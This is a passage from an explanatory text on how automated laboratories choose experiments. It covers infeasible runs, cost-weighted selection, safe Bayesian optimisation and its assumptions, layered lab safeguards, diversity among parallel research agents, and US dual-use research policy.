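Hickman and colleagues tested eleven strategies: random choice, three simple ways of handling failures, and seven versions of the classifier methods. In every test, a failure meant the candidate was infeasible, so the results don't show how the strategies handle failures with other causes, such as a dropped vial.

Some tests used artificial landscapes with infeasible regions, and each strategy ran 100 campaigns of 100 experiments. On the four landscapes with continuous settings, 63% to 94% of experiments failed when the selector ignored failures, because it kept proposing the same infeasible point. With random choice, 28% to 56% failed. Assigning each failed experiment the worst value seen so far reduced failures to between 3% and 9%, but most of the classifier methods found good conditions sooner. Assigning the worst value did particularly badly when the best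 condition was close to an infeasible region, because the penalty for a failure also counted against nearby conditions.

A strict threshold on the predicted chance of success can exclude the best condition. If that condition has a predicted 60% chance of working, an 80% threshold excludes it, and the selector may never run the similar experiments whose success would raise the prediction.

Two further tests used chemical data. In one, the selector searched 1,276 possible perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. Only 111 were stable according to calculations, and seven of those also had the right electronic properties. The search ended when the selector found one of the seven. In the other test, it looked for the strongest of 270 possible inhibitors of a protein involved in leukaemia. About 21% of the 270 counted as impossible to make. The approximate numbers below come from multiplying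 the reported average percentages.

| Strategy | Perovskites tried | Failures | Inhibitors tried | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 156 | 136 | 36 |
| Ignore failures | 114 | 99 | 21 | 7 |
| Record the worst value so far | 54 | 43 | 32 | 8 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 52 | 39 | 29 | 8 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.8 | 74 | 58 | 44 | 9 |

When more than 90% of candidates were infeasible, using the failures halved the length of the search, though the classifier was barely better than recording the worst value for each failure. When most candidates were feasible, ignoring failures worked as well as any other method. Ignoring failures was possible because the software never proposes the same item on a fixed list twice.

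The strictest threshold had the lowest failure rate on the inhibitors, 20% compared with 33% when the selector ignored failures. But it took about twice as many attempts, so it had slightly more failures in total. A laboratory that judged its selector by the percentage of failed runs would choose the slower search, even though it doesn't reduce the number of failures.

Hickman and colleagues say that, compared with ignoring failures, the 0.5 threshold avoided about 180 failed experiments in the perovskite test, but the averages in the table suggest about 60. They seem to have reached the larger figure by applying a 14% reduction in the failure rate to all 1,276 candidates, most of which neither strategy would have tried.

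They advise moderate caution by default and more when failures are expensive. They also suggest using old data or expert knowledge to estimate beforehand what share of the candidates is infeasible. All of this assumes that failures are only inconvenient. If a single failure could injure someone, the selector has to stay within safe limits from its first run.

### Whether anyone can make the molecule

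Chemists may not know whether they can make a molecule that software has designed. Some programs predict reaction outcomes, but Hickman and colleagues note that chemists usually regard these predictions as rough proxies for whether a synthesis will work.

Their inhibitor data came from an automated drug-discovery campaign by Desai and colleagues, who attempted 96 of the 270 molecules and made and measured 71, or 74%. Each molecule combined one of 10 templates with one of 27 partners through the same type of reaction. This should be a favourable case because every candidate had a plausible route, whereas a program that invents structures freely may propose molecules without one. If a molecule needed five steps and each worked 74% of the time, chemists would succeed in making it only 22% of the time.

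Hickman and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in outcomes for the other 174 molecules, which no one had attempted, so their inhibitor test is partly a simulation.

They also used the same molecules to look for drugs that act on three proteins at once. A selector that ignored failures proposed an infeasible molecule in 30% of its runs, compared with 21% for random choice. One likely reason is that a failed synthesis adds no data to the surrogate model, so the uncertainty about that molecule stays high, and the selector favours uncertain candidates.

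### Paying for information

An experiment may be feasible but cost more than it is worth. One simple rule is to score each experiment by dividing its expected gain by its cost. An experiment with a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.1 scores 10, and one with a gain of 5 and a cost of 1 scores 5. Ten runs of the cheaper experiment cost as much as one of the more expensive, and would be better value if the chemist learned something new from each.

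Often they repeat the same information. Suppose the gains are in bits, and the cheap run is a noisy measurement of something that the expensive run measures precisely. If the variance of the cheap run's noise is a third of the chemist's current variance, *n* cheap runs bring

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 3n) \text{ bits}$$

One cheap run yields 1 bit of information, but ten yield only 2.5 bits in total. Matching the expensive run's 5 bits would take 341 cheap runs, which would cost 34 times as much as the expensive run.

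The harm depends on how often the software updates its scores. If it refits the model after every run, it calculates that the second cheap run is worth only 0.4 bits and the third 0.26, and it switches to the expensive experiment after two cheap ones. But if it fills a whole batch from the first set of scores, it may give all ten places to the cheap measurement. Refitting does not help if the cheap runs share a fault that the model leaves out, such as a badly calibrated detector, because the software then counts every repeat as new evidence.

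The laboratory could instead subtract cost, weighted by λ from the general selection rule. It would then select the expensive run whenever λ is below about 4.4, but someone has to set λ.

#### The robot scientist

An early robot scientist, a forerunner of Adam, estimated what it would cost to finish its investigation into which yeast genes control which steps in the production of three amino acids. It tested yeast strains that each lacked one gene, adding different nutrients to see which ones restored growth.

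Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes 360 possible experiments on eight strains, using nine nutrients singly or in pairs. The relative prices of the nutrients ranged from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate. The robot had at most five rounds for each strain.

King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give the selection rule, which in slightly simplified notation is to choose the experiment *t* that minimises

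$$C_t + \bar{C}\,\big[\,p\,J_{+} + (1-p)\,J_{-}\big]$$

Here *C_t* is the price of the experiment, *p* is the chance that the yeast grows, and *C̄* is the average price of the remaining experiments. *J*₊ is roughly the number of further yes-or-no experiments needed to identify the right hypothesis if the yeast grows, and *J*₋ is roughly the number needed if it doesn't.

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and *C̄* is 100 (an invented figure). All four predict growth with anthranilate. With tryptophan or phosphoenolpyruvate, two predict growth and two don't.

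| Nutrient added | Price now | Expected price of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthranilate | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Tryptophan | 53 | 100 | 153 |
| Phosphoenolpyruvate | 9,375 | 100 | 9,475 |

A strategy of always choosing the cheapest experiment would select anthranilate, which would provide no information. The robot's rule selects tryptophan, which halves the number of hypotheses at a modest price.

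In the real experiments, King, Whelan and colleagues (*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, 2004) found that this strategy cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Much of the saving over random choice probably comes from one expensive reagent, phosphoenolpyruvate. If a pair of nutrients costs the sum of its parts, experiments with this reagent are a fifth of the total but account for 90% of the average price of a random pick. The threefold saving over always picking the cheapest experiment is better evidence that the strategy works.

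The robot was also faster than both alternatives and did as well as the best people who tried the task, but the functions of these genes were already known. Its readings of whether yeast had grown were wrong about 25% of the time, mostly because of contamination. If a single reading were enough to rule out a hypothesis, the correct hypothesis would survive five rounds only 24% of the time. A selector that considers cost therefore has to include the cost of controls and repeats.

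#### When cost is the objective

The objective in the OpenAI and Ginkgo campaign was the price of the ingredients per gram of protein, which doesn't include the price of running the experiments. The best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published one.

Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the published recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard workflow dispensed fixed amounts of both that were smaller than the recipe's. Going by the reported figures, the new mixture was about $390 cheaper per litre, and at least $250 of the saving came from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked with these smaller amounts, and the best one made 27% more protein per litre than the published recipe.

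Those figures come from small test tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture than in the wells of a 384-well plate. In the plates, the $422 recipe made only 0.29 grams of protein per litre. Another recipe cost $430 per gram in tubes and averaged 0.72 grams per litre in plates, although its replicates varied widely. A laboratory making proteins in these plates would probably prefer the $430 recipe, but a selector that minimised cost in tubes would reject it.

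## Hazards left out of the objective or priced too low

Most failed runs waste only time and materials, and the selector can learn from them. It can't safely learn about serious hazards this way, because a failed run may injure someone or wreck an instrument. Xu and colleagues point out that actions in physical experiments are often irreversible. The laboratory therefore has to decide beforehand how the selector should treat danger. It can penalize accidents in the objective, limit their probability, or ban some experiments outright.

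### Prices, limits and bans

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experiment P gains 10 points with a 2% risk of an accident, and experiment Q gains 8 points with no risk. If the objective subtracts *c* points per accident, P's expected score is 10 − 0.02*c*, which is higher than Q's whenever *c* is below 100. Even a penalty of almost ten times P's gain would therefore leave P ahead. Over 100 runs, P would gain 200 points more than Q before penalties, but it would cause two accidents on average, with an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one.

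A penalty that covers only an accident's immediate damage is too low if the accident also causes later losses. If the first accident closed the laboratory for the rest of the campaign, always choosing P would earn about 425 points on average, while always choosing Q would earn 800. A selector that scores one run at a time does not count the runs lost to the closure unless someone adds them to the penalty.

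The next table adds experiments R and S and compares a penalty of 150 points per accident, a 1% limit on each run's accident risk, and a ban on any experiment that could cause the accident.

| Experiment | Gain | Accident risk | Score at a price of 150 | Within the 1% limit? | Passes the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2% | 7.0 | No | No |
| Q | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 13 | 3% | 8.5 | No | No |
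| S | 8.5 | 0.9% | 7.2 | Yes | No |

The selector picks R under the price, S under the limit and Q under the ban. A price of 150 is high enough to reject P, but the selector then picks R, the most dangerous experiment on the list, because R's gain outweighs its penalty. A longer list is more likely to contain an experiment like R, just as the top scorer of a longer list was more likely to be hazardous.

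The probability limit excludes R no matter how large its gain. Below the limit, the selector ignores risk, so it chooses S over the perfectly safe Q for an extra half point. A hundred runs of S have a 60% chance of at least one accident. To keep that chance under 5%, the laboratory would need a limit of about 0.05% per run. It would also need a separate limit for each kind of harm, since a single limit treats a spill and an explosion alike. In this example, combining the limit with the price works better than either alone, because the limit removes P and R and the price then ranks Q above S.

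A ban is the simplest rule, but the software must be able to check it before the run. It can check a maximum temperature setting, but it can only predict the pressure that a new mixture will reach in a sealed vial. A ban on exceeding the vial's pressure rating therefore becomes, in practice, a limit on the predicted probability of exceeding it.

Both the price and the limit depend on the risk estimate. If the software estimates P's risk at 1% when it is really 2%, P scores 8.5 at a price of 150, beats Q, and meets a 1% limit.

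### How SafeOpt widens the safe range

Many methods for learning limits during a campaign would be unsuitable for a dangerous experiment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) uses "constrained optimisation" for methods in which only the final answer has to respect the limits and the search may break them. That is acceptable in a simulation. Safe optimisation requires every trial to respect the limits, and some methods in between allow a fixed number of violations.

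SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known safe method. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes it as the strict case of a more general rule with two settings: the share of trials that may violate a limit, and how reliably the method must stay within that share. SafeOpt sets the share to zero and lets the user choose the reliability.

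In the original version, one quantity was both the objective and the safety measurement. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to separate safety measurements, so the chemist could maximise yield while limiting pressure. Let the safety margin be the vial's rated pressure minus the pressure it reaches, which must never fall below zero. SafeOpt would then work as follows:

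1. The chemist supplies at least one temperature that she knows is safe.
2. The software fits a Gaussian process to the margins measured so far. For each temperature, it calculates a lower and an upper bound on the margin, μ ± βσ.
3. It adds a new temperature *x*′ to the safe set only if some temperature *x* already in the set satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L*·|*x* − *x*′| ≥ 0. Here ℓ is the lower bound on the margin, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the margin can change.
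4. Within the safe set, it marks the temperatures that could still turn out to give the best yield, and those where a good result would allow the set to grow.
5. The laboratory runs the marked temperature with the widest bounds, and the software returns to step 2.

Suppose the lower bound on the margin at 60 °C is 1.5 bar, and the margin can shrink by at most 0.1 bar per degree. The software can then allow anything up to 75 °C. If a run at 75 °C gives a lower bound of 0.6 bar, the safe range extends to 81 °C. If a run at 81 °C then gives a lower bound of 0.2 bar, the range extends to 83 °C, so the steps shrink as the margin runs out. If the best yield lies beyond an unsafe range of temperatures, SafeOpt will never reach it, because it can only extend the safe set from temperatures already established as safe.

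If the chemist had set *L* to 0.05 bar per degree, the software would have allowed 90 °C after the first run, even though the margin, at the rate it shrinks in this example, would reach zero at about 84 °C.

### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt's theorem promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no run in the whole campaign will be unsafe. It assumes that the starting point really is safe, that *L* is correct, that the measurement noise is well behaved, and that β is large enough. The theory supplies a formula for β after *t* runs:

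$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I_t + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) - 2\ln\delta}$$

*R* describes the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process. The matrix *K_t* contains the model's similarity values for each pair of tested settings, and *I_t* is the identity matrix. *B* is an upper limit on the true function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that are bigger or change more abruptly. Since *B* adds directly to β, a norm of 10 makes the bounds at least ten standard deviations wide on each side, whereas most users set β to 2 or 3.

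Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured what this shortcut costs. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with each of three settings:

| How they set β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with a norm of 2.5 where the true one was 10 | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, the guarantee permits about 100 unsafe runs, so the wrong norm led to thirteen times as many. The test was demanding because the safety threshold was close to the function's average value, which made a large part of the range unsafe. A laboratory with few dangerous settings would probably see fewer violations, but it would have trouble knowing in advance how well the shortcut suits its problem. In a companion test on 100 functions, bounds with β = 2 failed to contain the true function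 in 27% of datasets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

The formula doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to supply *B*. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterising the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. A chemist may know roughly how fast pressure rises with temperature, but she can't look up the norm of the pressure curve. If she picks a very large *B* to be careful, the bounds can become so wide that no new temperature qualifies as safe and the search gets stuck at its starting point. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can at present ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on *B*.

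The 2026 review of controller tuning found that most practical applications still use a constant β. It cites one project that reported safety violations caused by incorrect Gaussian process settings. The review also acknowledges that a constant β can produce usefully cautious behaviour, which seems fair as long as that behaviour isn't treated as guaranteed.

#### Replacing one assumption with another

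Fiedler and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't use the norm. They call it Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. It decides what is safe from the raw measurement *y*, the largest possible measurement error *E* and the slope limit *L*:

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$$

If the gauge shows a margin of 1.8 bar at 60 °C and is accurate to within 0.1 bar, the true margin is at least 1.7 bar. It shrinks by at most 0.1 bar per degree, so everything up to 77 °C is safe. This is certain if both limits hold. The Gaussian process now affects only which safe experiment comes next, so the chemist can adjust it without creating danger. However, LoSBO has not been proven to explore well, although it did in its developers' experiments.

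A slope limit is easier to discuss with a chemist than a norm, but it can still be wrong. Reactions speed up as they get hotter, and a mixture that is stable at 70 °C may start to decompose and release gas at 90 °C, so the slope at lower temperatures can be a poor guide. The laboratory can't measure *L* during the campaign either, because the runs needed to measure it would already have to be safe.

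In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) kept the norm and estimated it from data. Their software generates many random functions that fit the results so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses a value near the top of the range as *B*. They proved that the resulting search is safe with high probability and tested it on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. The proof requires a new assumption, that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms. If the real pressure curve has a sudden jump and the random functions rarely do, the estimate could be too low.

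Later methods also rely on prior assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), which changes how the bounds are calculated, still needs a set of settings known to be safe. Better mathematics won't remove this need because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, nobody can certify any course of action as safe without some assumption about how the unknown system behaves. The practical question is which assumptions laboratory staff can check.

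### A test on a particle accelerator

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of safe optimisation on large machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, including a proton accelerator with a beam of about 1.3 megawatts. Some protons stray from the beam and strike the equipment. The software had to reduce these losses by adjusting magnets, while keeping 224 signals, mostly currents and temperatures, below their limits. If any of them went too high, a separate protection system would stop the beam.

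At full beam intensity, with 16 magnets to adjust, the methods fared differently:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe search in the direction that looked most promising | Finished two runs without stopping the beam |
| Safe search of one magnet setting at a time | Stopped the beam; run ended after 110 steps |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method with no safety limits | Stopped the beam; run ended after 50 steps |

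Both safe methods combined the 224 limits into one by using only the signal closest to its limit, and neither kept a safety margin. Kirschner and colleagues think the combined signal may have changed too abruptly for the Gaussian process, or that noise pushed a signal over a limit it was already close to. The method that succeeded had the same weaknesses, so its two runs without a violation are only weak evidence that it was safer.

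An experiment at low intensity used five magnets and more cautious settings. All the safe methods finished without stopping the beam, while two methods without safety limits stopped it at steps 12 and 19. The safety margin probably helped, but low intensity also reduces losses, which leaves more room below the limits.

The protection system didn't depend on the optimiser, so a mistake caused some downtime but didn't damage the accelerator. The system also stopped the beam before the instruments recorded the violation, so nobody knows how far the signals went over the limit. Operators could watch plots of the predicted safe range and make the method more conservative if it seemed too aggressive. Kirschner and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the algorithm doesn't account for.

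### Finding the dose of a cancer drug

Doctors have faced the same problem for decades when testing new cancer drugs. In a first trial, they start with a low dose and raise it as results come in. They traditionally look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which no more than a set share of patients, often about a third, have a severe side effect in the first few weeks. Doctors accept some severe side effects because these patients are usually very ill and too low a dose may not help them.

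In 1998 the statisticians James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks published a method called escalation with overdose control. After each patient's result, the software updates a probability distribution over the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient then receives the dose *x* that satisfies

$$P(\text{maximum tolerated dose} < x \mid \text{data so far}) = 0.25$$

If the current estimate of the maximum dose is 100 ± 20 mg with a normal distribution, the next dose is 87 mg. After data from more patients narrow the estimate to 100 ± 8 mg, the next dose is 95 mg. The dose approaches the estimated maximum only as the estimate becomes more precise.

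Choosing this limit on probability also sets a weight on harm, even if the people choosing it are reluctant to assign one. A doctor would arrive at exactly the same dose by minimising the expected error, if each milligram above the maximum counted three times as much as each milligram below it. A limit of 10% would correspond to a ratio of nine to one.

However well the method controls overdoses, it still looks for the maximum tolerated dose, which doesn't account for side effects that are moderate or that appear after the first few weeks. This mattered less for chemotherapy that patients received for a short time. Many newer drugs act on a specific target in the cancer and may reach their full effect at a lower dose, and patients can take them for months or years. If moderate side effects led 8% of the remaining patients to stop treatment each month (an invented figure), a trial that followed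 each patient for one month would record 8% stopping, but 63% would have stopped by the end of a year.

The US Food and Drug Administration started Project Optimus in 2021 to change this. It encourages companies to compare several doses before approval and weigh how well patients tolerate each one over time against how well it works, instead of automatically choosing the highest tolerable dose.

### Safeguards outside the selector

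A self-driving laboratory can also place safeguards between the selector and the equipment. King says that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence from a language model is merely undesirable. *Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and proposes several layers of checks to deal with it.

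The first layer is a list of operating limits covering temperatures, pressures, incompatible chemicals and the space in which a robot may move. When the planning software requests an action, the system reserves the equipment and simulates the action from start to finish, because an experiment can begin and end in a safe state and still overheat in between. The equipment carries out the action only if the simulation stays within the limits, and sensors then confirm the result.

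*Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted that the temperature would shoot up to 300 °C, more than the cooling could handle, so the system rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the system accepted.

A second layer works while the experiment is running. It uses a control barrier function, a rule that restricts how fast the system may approach a limit. Let *h* be the distance to the limit. The simplest version of the rule is

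$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

With a limit of 80 °C and γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat at no more than 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the plan specifies 3 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller reduces the rate to 2 °C per minute and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The rule works only if the controls are strong enough. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no command will keep the temperature below the limit.

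*Safe-SDL* argues that an error would have to get through several independent layers before it could hurt anyone. The layers may be less independent than it claims. A thermometer that reads 15 °C too low would give the simulation, the controller and the final confirmation the same wrong temperature. The simulation is also least reliable for unfamiliar reactions, which a selector often chooses because uncertainty raises their scores. *Safe-SDL* recommends restricting such reactions until experiments have shown how much heat they release.

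Physical safeguards don't share these weaknesses. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens even if all the software is wrong. Some materials laboratories heat samples above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to intervene, so *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the total energy the equipment can release. This reduces the damage from any accident the selector could cause, including those nobody thought to put in the objective.

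The case for the whole design rests on theory and on existing systems that use parts of it. *Safe-SDL* doesn't compare accident rates in laboratories with and without these layers, so how much each layer helps is still unknown.

### Safety tests and accident records

LabSafety Bench tests whether language models can identify laboratory hazards, judge procedures and choose a response to an emergency. According to *Safe-SDL*, models often failed to recognise the danger in complex situations. Those tests used earlier models, and newer ones may do better. But even a much lower failure rate would matter in a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments, so it makes sense not to rely on the model's judgement alone.

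A model that knows the right answer may still act on it badly. *Labference* (2026) tested robots on choosing the right weight and placing it on a scale. A system controlled by a GPT model chose correctly in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped things. It would have scored full marks on a written safety test, but dropping a bottle of something corrosive would be an accident even if the robot had chosen the right bottle. The weighing task itself wasn't dangerous, and ten trials are too few to estimate a failure rate.

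Public records of accidents in self-driving laboratories are sparse. *Safe-SDL* lists four types of incident in chemical and biological work: reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, mix-ups that brought incompatible materials together, and departures from procedure that weakened biological containment. It gives no dates, places or injuries for them, and no count of experiments that ran without trouble, so the list can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

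The one incident it describes in some detail was a scientific failure that harmed no one. A synthesis made the intended product along with a by-product of the same mass. The instrument couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. In a different synthesis, continuing with the wrong compound could have been dangerous. The laboratory responded by adding a second kind of measurement.

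*Safe-SDL* suggests that laboratories pool anonymised reports of accidents and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they share many causes with accidents but involve no injury. At present, a laboratory has to base the risk figure in its objective on physical calculations, expert judgement or its own history. That history may understate the risk, since even 100 runs of experiment P have a 13% chance of passing without an accident.

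## What one experiment's score cannot see about a research programme

A chemist can include the risk of a burst vial in the score of a single experiment, because the damage doesn't depend on what else the laboratory is doing. Strategic considerations, by contrast, are effects that depend on other experiments, on other people, or on how someone later uses the result. For example, a careful measurement is worth much less if a rival group published the same result last week. A score based on the experiment alone can't capture that difference in value.

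The general selection rule accounts for past results through *D_t*, but it still scores each candidate separately. This causes problems when a laboratory fills a batch with the highest-scoring candidates, or when several agents each pick the candidate they score highest.

### Three candidates and two places

Suppose the chemist wants to know why her reaction fails on a related molecule. There is a 50% chance that water is ruining the catalyst and, independently, a 20% chance that the base is destroying the product. She has three possible tests, and each gives a clear answer:

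- Test A stirs the catalyst with a little water and checks whether it still works.
- Test B looks for the ruined catalyst in a sample from a failed run.
- Test C heats the product with the base and checks whether it survives.

Tests A and B each provide 1 bit of information, and test C provides 0.72 bits because its answer is easier to guess. The laboratory can run two tests.

| Pair | Sum of the separate scores | Information the pair brings |
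|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| A and C | 1.72 bits | 1.72 bits |

A selector that takes the top two scores runs A and B, and so tests the water twice. Changing the scores can't fix this in general, because no fixed set of three scores can place C both last and in the top two. C must be last because A and B would each be a better choice if there were room for only one test, but it must be in the top two when there is room for two.

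The software can solve the problem by choosing the batch one test at a time. After picking A, it recalculates how much information each remaining test would add to A. B now adds nothing and C still adds 0.72 bits, so it picks C. But this works only for overlaps the software has a record of, so it won't help if another agent or laboratory is already running C and the software has no record of that.

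Repetition can be useful. If A and B were each right only 90% of the time, with independent errors, A would provide 0.53 bits of information and B would add another 0.21.

### Agents that converge on the same idea

Research agents working in parallel can duplicate one another's work. Suppose nine agents can choose among nine research directions, one with a 30% chance of working and eight with a 20% chance each, and that extra agents don't improve a direction's chances. If every agent scores the directions separately and picks the best one, they all choose the same direction, and the team has a 30% chance of success. If they spread out, the chance that at least one direction works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁸, or 88%, even though eight of the agents have chosen a direction they scored lower.

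Wen and colleagues tested the effect of spreading out in their work on weak-to-strong supervision. They compared their nine agents, each of which began with its own vague direction, with another nine that had no assigned directions. Claude sorted every idea the agents proposed into one of eleven families, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering. At each step, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the ideas across the agents still at work:

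$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of agents whose current idea belongs to family *i*. Nine agents in nine different families would give an entropy of 3.17 bits. If seven were in one family and the other two each had their own, the entropy would be 0.99 bits.

The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, including self-training. Those with assigned directions stayed more spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Each condition had only one team, so luck could account for some of the difference. Entropy also measures the spread at only one moment, so a team whose agents moved together from one family to the next would always have low entropy, even if it eventually tried every family.

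During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it.

Critics of automated research often object that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues reply that, if taste means only picking directions that end in good results, researchers may need "just diversity". The later experiment on reducing bad behaviour in models is consistent with this, since starting from a researcher's idea made little difference. The vague directions may have helped because they differed from one another rather than because any of them was especially good. But people still wrote those directions, and diversity would not have helped if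 all nine had been hopeless.

### More papers on fewer topics

Something similar may be happening among human scientists. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of these papers (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

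Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. But as a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. The measure of range represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and takes the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, with reductions in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less in AI research.

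A 4.63% smaller diameter doesn't mean that 4.63% of topics disappeared. The study is also correlational, so AI papers could cluster together even if the tools had changed nobody's choice of topic, because scientists who work on popular problems with plenty of data have more reason to use AI. Hao and colleagues found that the career advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison doesn't explain the narrower range of topics. Most of the papers also used older kinds of machine learning, and the analysis of generative AI is preliminary. The study is only indirect evidence about software that chooses experiments.

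C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise*, the project's summary on a University of Chicago site, attributes the pattern to local incentives, which push scientists to optimise what they already know. It calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise". Such a system would need to correct for noise, or it might keep choosing experiments whose results are surprising only because of an equipment fault, such as a leaking injector.

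### Results that are safe to produce but not to spread

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how software for designing medicines could also propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules. The researchers worked entirely on a computer and made none of the molecules, so nobody was at risk of an accident, but someone else might use the results to cause harm.

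Whether such an experiment is worth running depends partly on who will see the outcome. Suppose a laboratory can publish a result in full or share it with a few trusted groups. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | Publish in full | Share with a few groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 6 |
| Expected harm from misuse | 12 | 1 |
| Net value | −2 | 5 |

A selector that assumes full publication rejects a useful experiment. One that omits misuse scores the experiment 10 and gives the laboratory no reason to restrict the result. The laboratory has to choose the experiment and the form of disclosure together to get the right answer. Even then, the estimate of harm depends on what other people have published, because two results that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination.

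#### The US rules in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. The ban also covers work that doesn't aim at such an outcome but has a substantial risk of producing it. If the outcome is only a possibility, an agency may fund the work after an independent body has reviewed and recommended it.

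The policy mostly exempts purely computational research. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent based on those designs. An exercise like that of Urbina and colleagues would probably fall outside the policy, because theirs was done entirely on a computer and didn't involve a biological agent.

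The policy treats information as a potential hazard and requires researchers to consider that risk when they assess a proposal, but it doesn't set up a general system for approving papers. A project's safeguards can include warning a journal's publisher before submitting a manuscript, and the policy suggests that editors consider stricter review than usual. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the rules aren't meant to hinder basic or applied research or its publication.

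Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, which must set up their own review committees by 16 January 2027. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research continues until the guidance and the review process are in place. The policy only partly covers privately funded work. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report such research each year even if someone else pays for it, while those that receive none are only encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight.

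Researchers must assess a project before they apply for funding and keep reassessing it afterwards. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. These rules are hard to apply to automated selection, because nobody can list a campaign's later experiments in advance if they depend on earlier results. A selector could reach a prohibited experiment through a series of small steps that each scored well.

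The policy would be difficult to turn into a hard constraint. The old rules relied on lists, which software can check easily but which miss whatever nobody foresaw. The new rules rely on judgement, since they count an outcome as a potential one if experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria that both experts and AI reviewers could apply. Software could check such criteria more reliably, but a selector might then favour experiments that only just satisfied them.

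### Research that is hard to score

A research programme also has to divide its effort between kinds of work, some much easier to score than others. In AI, capabilities research is work to make models more able, and alignment research is work to make them behave as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research gets weaker feedback than capabilities research does.

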